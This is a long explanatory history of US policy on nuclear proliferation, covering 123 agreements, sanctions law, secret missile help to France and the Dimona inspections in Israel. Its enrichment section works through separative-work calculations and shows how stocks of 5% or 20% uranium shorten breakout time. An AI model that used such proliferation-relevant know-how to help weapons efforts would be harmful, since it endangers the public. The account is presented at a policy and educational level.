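# How the United States Has Treated Nuclear Proliferation by Allies and by Adversaries

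## Nuclear technology, safeguards and American sanctions

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and has opposed their spread for most of the time since, though more forcefully in some cases than in others. It has used treaties, export controls, sanctions and, against some states, war.

In the mid-1970s South Korea tried to buy a pilot plant from France that could have separated plutonium for bombs. The Ford administration pressured Seoul into giving up the purchase, and Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, counts the episode as a success in keeping an ally from proliferating. A decade later, Washington sent aid to Pakistan while Pakistan was building a bomb. Either project could have produced the same few kilograms of bomb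 material, so the technology does not explain the difference in treatment. American law explains it only in part, because it leaves most of the deciding judgments to the President.

### Allies, partners and adversaries

An ally is a state that the United States has a treaty duty to defend, such as South Korea. A partner cooperates closely with Washington without a defence treaty. Israel, India and Saudi Arabia are partners, and so was Pakistan in the 1980s. "Friendly state" covers both allies and partners. An adversary is a state that Washington treats as hostile at the time in question. In the opening contrast, the ally had to stop and the partner received the aid, which is the reverse of what one might expect.

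States can move between these classes while keeping the nuclear equipment they have already acquired. Iran is the standard example. Lawfare's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation Through 123 Agreements* recounts that the United States helped build Tehran's first research reactor in 1967, trained Iranian scientists and backed the shah's plan for 20 reactors in 20 years. The 1979 revolution ended the cooperation and made Iran an adversary, but the reactor remained there. Advocates of strict rules on exports to friendly states can cite this history, though it also shows that the United States gave the danger little weight while the two countries were friends.

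Nor is a civil nuclear agreement with Washington proof of friendship. China and Russia both have one.

### Enrichment

Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily in reactors and bombs; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapons designers want about 90%. Enrichment plants usually use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gaseous form so that the heavier isotope drifts outward. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators connect many of them in cascades. A cascade that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators feed the product back in or rearrange the piping.

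Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives the definition:

$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (1-2x)\ln\frac{1-x}{x}$$

Here $P$, $T$ and $F$ are the masses of product, waste ("tails") and feed, and each $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. $V$ is a value function, an idea that the physicist Paul Dirac developed in 1941, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*. It is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the material approaches purity in either isotope, so $W$ is the value that comes out of the plant minus the value that went in. The amount of feed follows from conservation of mass, in the form that Energy Education's *Separative work unit* derives:

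$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_P - x_T}{x_F - x_T}$$

Take 1 kg of 90% uranium, made from natural feed with waste at 0.3%. The feed is 0.897/0.00411, or about 218.25 kg, which leaves 217.25 kg of waste. The three values of $V$ are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Then

$$W = 1.758 + 217.25 \times 5.771 - 218.25 \times 4.869 \approx 193 \text{ SWU}.$$

By the same calculation, the plant needs about 19 kg of intermediate product at 5%, or 4.6 kg at 20%, to end with 1 kg at 90%.

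| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 19.1 kg | 137 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

The percentages look wrong at first, since 5% seems a long way from 90%. But most of the labour consists of getting rid of uranium-238, and by the time the material reaches 5% more than nine tenths of the original mass has already gone out as waste. (The shares assume that every stage strips its waste down to 0.3%. A plant in a hurry could throw away richer waste, which saves work and uses up more feed.)

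A plant that would need a year to make one bomb's worth of 90% uranium from natural feed would need about 15 weeks if it started with a stock of 5% fuel, and about five weeks if it started with 20% material, not counting the time to rearrange the cascades. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association makes the same point about 20% material in The Pulse of NH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*. A government with a civil enrichment plant and a large stock of ordinary fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment work for a bomb, perhaps without wanting one.

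### Reprocessing

The other route uses a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also works in bombs. The used fuel is too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding, and the plutonium cannot be used in a weapon until it is separated from the rest of the fuel. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium chemically. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so separating them does not require the laborious sorting of isotopes.

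Reprocessing also has civil uses. The recovered plutonium can be reused as reactor fuel, and some governments see reprocessing as part of managing their nuclear waste. A reprocessing plant therefore doesn't by itself show whether its owner wants weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), a nuclear program without enrichment or reprocessing plants generally poses little proliferation risk. This is why American diplomacy has concentrated on those plants much more than on reactors.

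Economics sometimes helps to separate civilian from military motives. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, a 1975 paper for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, noted that South Korea's power industry would not need reprocessing for several years, and perhaps not for the foreseeable future. That does not prove South Korea had a weapons program, but it rules out the needs of its power industry as a reason for haste.

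### The treaty and the inspectors

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which means the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its members to pursue disarmament. It does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a member may build plants for either and stockpile fuel, provided it declares the work and admits inspectors. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, so they did not break the treaty by building bombs, and any penalty had to come from outside it.

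The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and accounts for nuclear material under measures called safeguards. Safeguards can be limited to particular items, such as one imported reactor and its fuel, in which case they do not restrict what the owner does at other facilities. Full-scope safeguards, which the IAEA calls comprehensive, cover all the nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The NPT requires them of non-nuclear-weapon states.

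Even full-scope safeguards have a large gap. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026) explains that in practice they let inspectors look at what the government has declared, which would not include a secret plant. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement, widens the IAEA's power to demand information and to investigate undeclared sites. By September 2026, 160 countries had signed one and 146 of the protocols were in force. Kerr and Nikitin's table lists Argentina and Brazil as the only countries with American nuclear cooperation agreements but no Additional Protocol.

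Inspectors can warn that a government is diverting nuclear material, but they cannot stop it. When a partner asks to reprocess American-origin fuel in a newer plant, American law requires officials to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the material could become a bomb. Such early warning is harder to get when uranium is already enriched. A stock at 20% leaves inspectors and governments a tenth of the time that natural uranium would.

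### How a 123 agreement passes Congress

An American company may export a reactor or its fuel only if the United States has an agreement with the buyer's government under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The agreement does not guarantee any exports, and each one still needs its own licence.

Section 123 sets nine conditions. Safeguards on what the United States supplies must continue indefinitely, and a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept full-scope safeguards. The buyer may not use the goods for explosives or any other military purpose, and it needs American consent to pass them on or to enrich or reprocess American material. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device, the United States may demand the return of what it supplied. The conditions do not require the buyer to give up enrichment and reprocessing. An agreement that does require this, and also includes the Additional Protocol,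 meets what specialists call the gold standard. The United Arab Emirates accepted that standard in 2009, but the Saudi agreement before Congress in December 2026 does not include it.

The President sends Congress the text of a nuclear cooperation agreement, an assessment of the proliferation risk and a written finding that the agreement will not pose an unreasonable risk to American security. Congress then has 30 days of consultation through its foreign affairs committees, followed by 60 days of formal review. If Congress does nothing, the agreement may take effect. But if the President has exempted the buyer from one of the nine conditions set by law, Congress must first pass a resolution of approval.

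The 90 days are "days of continuous session", which can take much longer than three months. The count includes weekends but excludes days on which either house has adjourned for more than three days, and the final adjournment of a Congress resets it to zero. President George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Russia on May 13, 2008. Almost four months later, on September 8, the count stood at 59, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement with Russia*. Congress expected to adjourn on day 77, and the count would then have had to start again in a new Congress. Bush withdrew the agreement on September 8 because of Russia's military action in Georgia.

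Congress once had more power over these agreements. In the 1970s, according to a Ford Library paper, the two houses could block an agreement by a concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overturn executive decisions in this way. The case concerned deportation, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* applies its reasoning to concurrent resolutions in general. Congress then rewrote section 123, and it now has to enact a joint resolution where it once had only to adopt a concurrent one, according to the notes in CounselStack's *42 U.S.C. · Chapter 23*.

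The President who negotiated an agreement can veto a joint resolution against it. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses, so 34 senators can save an agreement that every other member of Congress opposes. The deadline also favors him, because he has ten days to act on a resolution and any override must come before the 90 days run out. The Senate has fast-track rules that force a vote, but the House has none, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) points out, so the majority party there can decline to schedule one. The review is therefore a weak formal check on a determined President, though Congress can still shape an agreement by raising objections early, while the President needs its goodwill for something else.

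### The parts of a sanctions law

American sanctions laws on proliferation have different targets but share a structure. Each specifies the conduct that triggers it, a penalty, and an official who must certify that the facts meet the law's requirements. Most also allow the penalty to be waived. The Symington, Glenn and Pressler amendments, under which Pakistan could lose aid, follow this pattern, as does section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act, added by the export law of 1978.

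Section 129 ends American nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device, ends or materially violates its IAEA safeguards, or does work of "direct significance" for making nuclear explosives without enough progress toward stopping. The President may waive the cutoff if he determines that it would seriously harm non-proliferation goals or otherwise endanger American security. Congress then has 60 days to object, again by a joint resolution that he can veto.

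In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Section 129 applies to a state "that is found by the President" to have done one of these things. A President who does not want to punish a friendly state can make the finding and waive the penalty, which requires giving Congress his reasons. He can also decline to make the finding, in which case he does not have to waive anything or send Congress his reasons. The statute does not mention allies or adversaries, but the President can treat them differently when he makes these decisions.

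Legislators who distrust the President can block trade or aid unless he certifies that the other state has behaved. According to Kerr and Nikitin, Congress did this to China in 1985, when it approved a nuclear agreement but barred export licences until the President had vouched for Chinese conduct. It added further conditions after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and no President signed the certifications until Bill Clinton did in January 1998. Under such a law, the President can still judge the other state's conduct generously, but he must sign a certification before trade or aid can go ahead.

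Some conditions are less strict than they appear. A 2019 law forbids the President to send Congress the proliferation assessment for a state that is not applying an Additional Protocol. This would seem to block most new agreements with such states, but the ban lapses 90 days after he submits a report on why the agreement serves American interests.

### Loans, troops and force

Sanctions laws cover only a small part of what Washington can withhold. It also sells arms, stations troops, lends money, supplies reactor fuel and promises to defend other states, and it can make any of these conditional on nuclear restraint. The papers on South Korea show officials considering several of these together. Lodal and Elliott discussed an Export-Import Bank loan for the country's second American-built reactor and an export licence for a final shipment for the first, and they complained that the State Department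 had ignored the effect on the defence relationship. Another memorandum, in the files of the National Security Archive, proposed telling Seoul that it would lose $249 million in reactor credits if it went ahead.

Leverage, the power to change a state's choice by threatening to withhold something it needs, is greatest over friends, because they are the ones receiving help. But threatening to withdraw military protection can backfire. A state may want a bomb because it fears abandonment, and a threat to remove troops confirms that fear. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* finds that South Korean weapons-related work continued after 1976, partly in response to American moves to pull out nuclear weapons and an infantry division. Threatening to withhold a loan is safer, since losing it gives a state no new reason to want a weapon.

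Adversaries receive no American troops or reactor loans, so the United States has little such support to withdraw. It can press other countries to cut their trade with an adversary, or go further and use sabotage, such as the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, or open force. WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that the 2026 war against Iran was meant in part to destroy the country's nuclear program. The United States had helped build Iran's first research reactor.

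## Help for Britain and France and the turn to a general rule, 1945–1976

For its first two decades as a nuclear power, the United States had no general rule about which other countries could have the bomb. It ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, later shared warhead designs with the British, and for years refused France the same help.

British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt promised Winston Churchill that the collaboration would continue after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that collaboration by forbidding officials to give weapons information to any foreign government. The law was meant to protect secrets, and Washington made no serious attempt to stop the British from building their own bomb, which they tested in October 1952.

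In 1958 Congress amended the act so that an ally could receive design information if it had already made substantial progress on weapons of its own. This created an odd incentive for allies that wanted American help with a bomb to make progress on one by themselves first. Only Britain met the requirement, and it signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States in July. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, points out that their cooperation is still integral to Britain's nuclear submarine force.

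According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, President Dwight Eisenhower favored spreading nuclear capabilities to key NATO allies and was willing to share weapons technology with France, but the act prevented it. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, preferred to delay. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) gives two possible explanations for Eisenhower's position in its discussion of Nicholas Miller's history of American non-proliferation policy. He may have believed that a few armed allies would not lead other countries to follow, or he may have thought that nobody could stop the spread anyway.

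France tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Kennedy administration then hardened the American position against helping the French program. Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that such help would make the Germans significantly more likely to want nuclear weapons (Burr 2011, *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*). Yet in December 1962 Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines. President Lyndon Johnson put the refusal to help France into a formal directive in April 1964.

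### The Gilpatric committee

After China tested a bomb in October 1964, Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, to recommend a policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Dalton, some officials in Washington wanted to prevent all further proliferation, others would have let a few more allies have weapons, and others thought the United States should learn to live with many nuclear powers. Gilpatric told the committee at its first meeting that people inside the government were asking whether proliferation was inevitable.

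The committee's members initially disagreed but reached unanimous conclusions. The Office of the Historian's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* concluded that every new nuclear force would harm the United States, even a primitive one held by a friendly country. Each would complicate the balance with the Soviet Union and alarm the new power's neighbours. American influence would shrink as more countries could defend themselves or threaten others, and voters might favour isolation to avoid another country's nuclear war.

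The committee considered the most tempting exception, letting India or Japan build weapons as a counterweight to China, but rejected it because it did not believe that the spread would stop there. It thought an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably lead Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to make similar decisions, and that it would then be unrealistic to expect West Germany and other European countries to abstain. India, Pakistan and Israel did build bombs, while Japan, Egypt and West Germany did not. But the committee was predicting what would happen without a much greater American effort, and some of that effort followed, so the countries that abstained don't show that it was wrong.

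Its recommendations would have changed how the United States dealt with friends more than with enemies. The committee wanted an early non-proliferation treaty and was ready to put "strong pressure" on West Germany, France, India, Japan, Israel, Egypt and Sweden to join. It asked for economic penalties that the President could impose quickly and that were strong enough to reverse a decision to build a bomb. The United States might promise to act if someone attacked India with nuclear weapons, and might help India with prestigious scientific projects. India might lose aid if it built nuclear weapons. Japan would get a firmer defence commitment. The committee also wanted to revise the 1958 amendment, because it gave other countries an implicit reason to develop advanced weapons.

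The members also did not think Washington could urge restraint on other countries while it was in an arms race with Moscow. They proposed a comprehensive test ban, an end to the production of bomb material, and cuts of perhaps 30% in long-range missiles and bombers. They wanted Soviet help too, and thought Moscow would probably give it because several of its own neighbours might acquire nuclear weapons.

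Johnson received the report on January 21, 1965, publicly thanked the members for their "patient and searching counsel", and committed himself to nothing. The next day, The Washington Post's *JOHNSON GETS REPORT ON NUCLEAR POLICIES* (1965) described the administration's intentions as unclear. On January 23, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent the report to a few senior officials with Johnson's order not to show it to anyone else without his approval. Bundy included a 13-page draft directive to carry out the recommendations, but Johnson never issued it. The report therefore stated a general rule that the administration had not yet adopted. Scholars disagree about how much the Chinese test itself changed policy.

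William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the case publicly in *Foreign Affairs* later that year. In a passage that Dalton quotes, he wrote that "limited" proliferation assumed both that Washington could choose which countries got the bomb and that the United States, with commitments all over the world, could stay out of a conflict large enough for nuclear weapons to matter. He found each premise implausible and the two inconsistent with each other. The charge of inconsistency makes sense if Washington can select new nuclear powers only by being closely involved in their security, because that involvement would also draw it into their wars.

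Dalton cites the Suez crisis of 1956 as a case in which an ally was hard to control. Britain already had the bomb when it invaded Egypt with France and Israel over strong American objections, and the invasion brought a Soviet nuclear threat. Washington had to use economic coercion to make the allied forces withdraw. Because the coercion worked, one can argue that the United States could still control a nuclear-armed ally, although the economic pressure came only after the invasion.

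### West Germany

Of America's allies, West Germany worried Washington and Moscow most. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, which left open getting them some other way. American officials first tried to satisfy it with a share in a joint nuclear force. The main proposal was a multilateral fleet of missile-carrying ships with crews from several NATO countries, and Britain later suggested a broader Atlantic Nuclear Force. Under the terms the Gilpatric committee described, no missile could be fired without American consent, and the non-nuclear members would promise not to acquire nuclear weapons of their own.

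The committee could not agree whether such a force was necessary. Several members thought the Germans might eventually build a bomb without it. Others believed more consultation on nuclear planning would be enough, especially since France and the Soviet Union would strongly oppose a German bomb. In this context, the report said Washington could make clear to the Germans that keeping American troops in their country would be inconsistent with an independent German arsenal. A third group wanted to stress reunification, which a German bomb would make impossible.

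The troop proposal was one option in a secret paper. It is evidence that senior advisers saw the garrison as leverage, but not that Johnson delivered the threat. In July 1965 Secretary of State Dean Rusk discussed the committee's report with the West German ambassador, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary of State Rusk* (1965). The joint fleet was never established. In 1966 NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group, which gave the Germans a voice in planning but no control over the use of the weapons. The treaty that opened for signature in 1968 closed the other routes to a German bomb.

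Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and went ahead with American ratification of the NPT, but in February, in National Security Decision Memorandum 6, he told officials not to pressure other countries, particularly West Germany, to follow. West Germany signed anyway in November, under a new government led by Willy Brandt, and ratified in 1975. Its dependence on American protection, the certainty of Soviet and French opposition, and the change of government at home all contributed to its restraint. Earlier American pressure was also part of the background.

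### Missile help for France

The State Department and the arms control agency took the NPT seriously. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were equivocal about it, and they thought a better French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union. In December 1969 the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles. Nixon met President Georges Pompidou in February 1970 and decided to be "forthcoming". This reversed the policy of three previous administrations, although France had left NATO's military structure four years earlier.

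Some of Nixon's officials objected. Gerard Smith, who now ran the arms control agency, wrote "please don't" to Kissinger and warned of damage to relations with Germany and to arms talks with Moscow. Other allies might have asked for the same treatment. The White House therefore kept the program secret, and in March 1971 Nixon approved what Kissinger called minimal aid. The United States would help France make its existing missiles more reliable but not develop new ones. It would also discuss how to store and handle nuclear weapons safely.

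Much of the American help with French missiles was ordinary engineering. John Foster, the Pentagon's former research director, described this work to the French defence minister, Robert Galley, on August 31, 1973, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Americans had helped the French bond solid propellant to the missile casing, stop corrosion in high-pressure nitrogen tanks, and fix electrical connectors and hydraulics. They had also worked on gyroscope drift, which could force a submarine to surface and check its position by the stars. Hardening missiles against the effects of nearby nuclear explosions was more difficult, and that work had just begun.

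The United States relaxed its limits as the French asked for more. In 1970 the Pentagon refused them a star-tracking navigation system because it could make their missiles accurate enough to attack Soviet missile silos. By March 1973 Nixon had approved information on hardening and on Soviet missile defences. In June 1975 President Gerald Ford added technology for missiles that drop several warheads on one target, but not for aiming each warhead at a different target.

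Galley hoped American help would let France have weapons by 1978 or 1979 that it could otherwise build only in 1984. Accounts differ on how much France needed the help. Foster called the French nuclear program the worst in the world. Richard Ullman, the Princeton political scientist who revealed the cooperation in *Foreign Policy* in 1989, spoke to former officials who considered the program highly sophisticated.

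### Negative guidance

Help with warheads posed a legal problem that help with missiles did not. The Atomic Energy Act let a President give an ally secret design data only if he determined that doing so carried no unreasonable risk and that the ally was making "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. Congress would also have had to approve cooperation on design. The NPT was less of an obstacle, because it counts France as a nuclear-weapon state and its ban on helping others to make weapons covers only help to states without that status.

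"Negative guidance" was meant to get around the act. France wanted to choose among three designs for the primary, the fission explosive that sets off a thermonuclear warhead. French scientists would describe the designs to a few Americans, and Galley offered to show them all of France's atomic data. The Americans knew from their own tests which approaches had failed. They would comment on each French idea, saying that one was wrong or another too complicated, but would supply no drawings or figures. The French could then drop the bad designs without paying to test them. Galley planned to hide the source from his own laboratories by presenting the advice as conclusions from France's latest tests.

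Kissinger and Galley believed that none of this needed approval from Congress. Their position is weak, because if France has three designs and an American expert rules out two, he has identified the third, and the act was meant to control that information however he phrased it. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Galley in September 1973 that the United States could probably give negative guidance without a legal problem, but called it a delicate matter. In *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft told Kissinger that the Pentagon was worried about proceeding without a formal presidential determination.

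A memorandum of September 24, 1973 in the Wilson Center Digital Archive records that officials had agreed to give guidance on the French trigger in mid-October. They postponed the meeting, war broke out in the Middle East, and relations with Paris worsened. At the end of 1974 a Pentagon official described the warhead topics as essentially dormant. In 1975 Kissinger advised Ford, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, not to pursue subjects that required congressional approval, including warhead design, and Ford agreed. That August President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked Ford for more negative guidance, this time on submarines and multiple warheads. In November an American official told a French visitor that help with the trigger was still unauthorised because of the act, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting with M. Conze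 of France, November 24, 1975*.

The declassified papers thus document the plan but do not show Americans carrying it out. Tertrais, in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, nevertheless takes them as confirmation that Washington used the method, and notes that Giscard mentioned it in his memoirs. Ullman's sources said that cooperation was most intense in the Carter years, but admitted that nobody really knew what the scientists told each other over lunch once they had permission to talk. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that when Ullman's article appeared, France confirmed that it had received technical help, and American officials said that the exchange had broken no law.

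Censors still withhold passages that might settle the question. A status paper from December 1974, published by the Office of the Historian, mentions "valuable help over the past year", and then a line and a half is missing. A two-page memorandum from 1976 remains entirely closed, and French law severely restricts access to France's nuclear records. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that senior officials were willing to evade the act in 1973 and had become more cautious by 1975, but what happened after that is uncertain.

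### What Washington wanted from Paris

On June 1, 1973, Nixon told Pompidou that his offer of nuclear help had no political conditions. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* of August 17 records Kissinger telling Schlesinger and Foster that the program was "a totally cynical exercise". He wanted to use France to break up the unity of the European Community, which he feared would become a bloc against the United States. He wanted to give the French "tidbits" and an impression of progress. But he also wanted the French force to work, partly because a failure before the next election might bring a neutralist government to power.

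The strategy assumed that Paris would make concessions in return for help it had not yet received. During the Middle East war that October, France and other European allies opposed American policy, and Washington let Galley know that this had removed the political basis for the earlier understandings. American officials slowed the existing programs and held back new ones. Pompidou and his foreign minister complained bitterly that the Americans had broken their word, but they did not change their position. Late in 1974 France offered $100 million to settle an American claim over the removal of US forces from its territory, and Ford then agreed to expand cooperation. The two may be connected, since the outgoing defense secretary had suggested in early 1973 asking for a settlement in return for more help, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence.

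Washington had less success in asking France to restrain its nuclear exports. In March 1976 Kissinger objected to the sale of a French reprocessing plant to Pakistan. The French foreign minister replied that he saw no reason to delay signing and called the American campaign "tendentious", according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. That spring Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld urged a review of the whole assistance program and suggested that Ford say nothing to Giscard about a planned nuclear materials test until it was finished. Ford decided to go ahead and consider leverage later.

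## Israel: inspections, then acceptance, from 1960

French nuclear exports worried American officials long before the sale to Pakistan. In 1958 Israel secretly began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. According to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), American officials did not work out what the site was for until December 1960. A few months later the CIA estimated that Israel could produce nuclear weapons within the decade.

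Israel was a partner with strong support among Americans, and the United States was not bound by treaty to defend it. This made the reactor awkward to oppose, because a government that would not guarantee Israel's borders could not easily deny it a last means of defence. But John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, feared that there would be 20 or 30 nuclear powers within a decade or two. He had little hope of persuading West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons if he could not persuade a small friendly state.

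### Kennedy's letters

Kennedy had no legal basis for demanding inspections of Dimona, because the United States had not helped to build it and Israel had violated no international agreement, as the National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* points out. American scientists toured the site in May 1961 and September 1962, but Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* describes both tours as stage-managed. U.S. officials then decided that visits had to take place every six months to be credible. Removing a reactor's fuel early yields the best plutonium for bombs, and the State Department warned that Israel could do this twice a year, so annual visits might miss a whole cycle.

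In January 1963 intelligence analysts estimated that Dimona, running at full capacity, could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. They had no evidence either way about a reprocessing plant, which Israel would need to extract the plutonium from the used fuel. They thought Israel might have a very limited nuclear force by 1967 or 1968, which turned out to be about right.

In April Kennedy asked for the twice-yearly visits. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion replied instead about a new declaration by Egypt, Syria and Iraq that called for "the liberation of Palestine". He warned of another Holocaust and asked for a security guarantee. Kennedy refused because an open guarantee would damage American relations with the Arab states. He was therefore asking Israel to forgo a bomb without offering the protection that might have replaced it. On May 27 Ben-Gurion offered annual visits like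 the earlier ones, according to a memorandum in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*.

Kennedy's next letter, dated June 15, set out detailed conditions for the visits and came close to an ultimatum. Ben-Gurion resigned before the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, could deliver it. On July 5 Barbour gave nearly the same letter to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol. In it, Kennedy warned that American "commitment to and support of Israel" could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about the nuclear program. The Times of Israel's *Kennedy warned Eshkol US support was ‘jeopardized’ without nuclear inspections* quotes the passage, which begins "As I wrote Mr. Ben-Gurion", so Kennedy was presenting the threat as one he had already made.

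Kennedy did not name any sale or grant he would stop, but many of Eshkol's advisers took the letter as an ultimatum. After more than six weeks, Eshkol accepted regular visits in principle but did not commit to two a year. He also asked Kennedy not to share the results with Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Kennedy agreed for the time being, although he thought reassuring Egypt might keep it from seeking its own bomb.

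### What the visitors saw

American teams visited Dimona once a year from 1964 to 1969. The visits were a weak check even without Israeli deception. The US Atomic Energy Commission preferred to send other technical experts instead of its regular safeguards inspectors, because other governments might suspect the inspectors of spying if they went to Dimona. Algie Wells, a commission official, acknowledged in 1963 that these experts could not do the accounting on which safeguards depend, and that their visits would give no assurance that Israel was keeping Dimona's material out of weapons.

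Israel also deceived the Americans. According to the National Security Archive, it told them in 1961 that it planned a reprocessing plant, in 1962 that it had no such plans, and in 1964 that it had delayed a pilot plant. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, described to the Sunday Times a plutonium plant hidden underground there, which the American inspectors had never found.

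Some Americans had doubts at the time. James Spain, a State Department planner, raised the "disquieting thought" that Dimona might be innocent and Israel might build a weapon elsewhere. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told diplomats in Tel Aviv that he was nearly certain Israel had a weapons project, according to an archive posting that Tokyo Progressive republished. Most of Lyndon Johnson's officials, however, believed Israel had no plans to produce plutonium for weapons.

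The 1969 team found its visit so restricted that it could not make a "full examination". Barbour asked Prime Minister Golda Meir for another visit but did not get one. The team also blamed its own government, which it thought was unwilling to support a real inspection with direct questions.

### What it means to "introduce" a weapon

From 1965 Israel promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In early 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Foreign Minister Abba Eban that Israel's attitude to proliferation was the only major issue that could have a disastrous effect on US-Israeli relations, according to a record in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. President Johnson was then considering Israel's request for aircraft, and he sold Israel 48 Skyhawk jets that year.

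Two years later, Israel wanted to buy 50 F-4 Phantoms, and the NPT was open for signature. In a paper published by the Office of the Historian, Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, proposed selling the planes on the condition that Israel ratify the treaty, allow inspections of specified sites twice a year, and refrain from acquiring nuclear weapons or strategic missiles without American knowledge or consent.

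On November 8, 1968, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told Warnke that Israel had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel", even for 50 Phantoms. He objected to the word "inspect" because, he said, an inspector at Dimona, unlike a visitor, was not a guest. Warnke offered to write "visit" instead, but he wanted the visits to include missile plants, a much larger demand than the new wording suggested. Israeli representatives then appealed to the White House, and within days Warnke's superior told him to drop the draft agreement.

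Warnke still tried to find out what Israel meant by its earlier promise not to introduce nuclear weapons. On November 12 Rabin argued that an untested device was not a usable weapon, so a country introduced nuclear weapons only when it tested or publicly acknowledged them. Warnke replied that the United States had used the Hiroshima bomb without testing it first, and held that possession was enough. In the letters that closed the sale, Israel repeated its promise and agreed not to carry nuclear weapons on American aircraft, while Warnke recorded the American view that "physical possession and control" counted as introduction.

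Warnke concluded from Rabin's argument that Israel already had the bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*, parts of the CIA had believed this since 1966 and Johnson had learned it in the summer of 1968, but apparently nobody told Rusk. In January 1968 the State Department was still "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" that no weapons program existed. Rusk and Warnke were therefore bargaining to keep Israel from getting a bomb that Johnson had reason to think it already had. Warnke did keep one means of pressure, because the contract allowed Washington to cancel the sale in "unusual and compelling circumstances", and he wrote in his letter that a breach of Israel's promises would qualify.

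### The review of 1969

Warnke stayed at the Pentagon briefly after Richard Nixon took office. On February 15, 1969, he urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to make a sustained effort to stop the Israeli program, and Laird agreed. Joseph Sisco, who ran Middle East policy at the State Department, thought Israel might soon have every component ready, with only final assembly and testing left. But he doubted that Washington could do much about it. He thought an unequivocal threat would mean open pressure on Israel and a political fight at home, and that half measures such as delaying arms would be futile.

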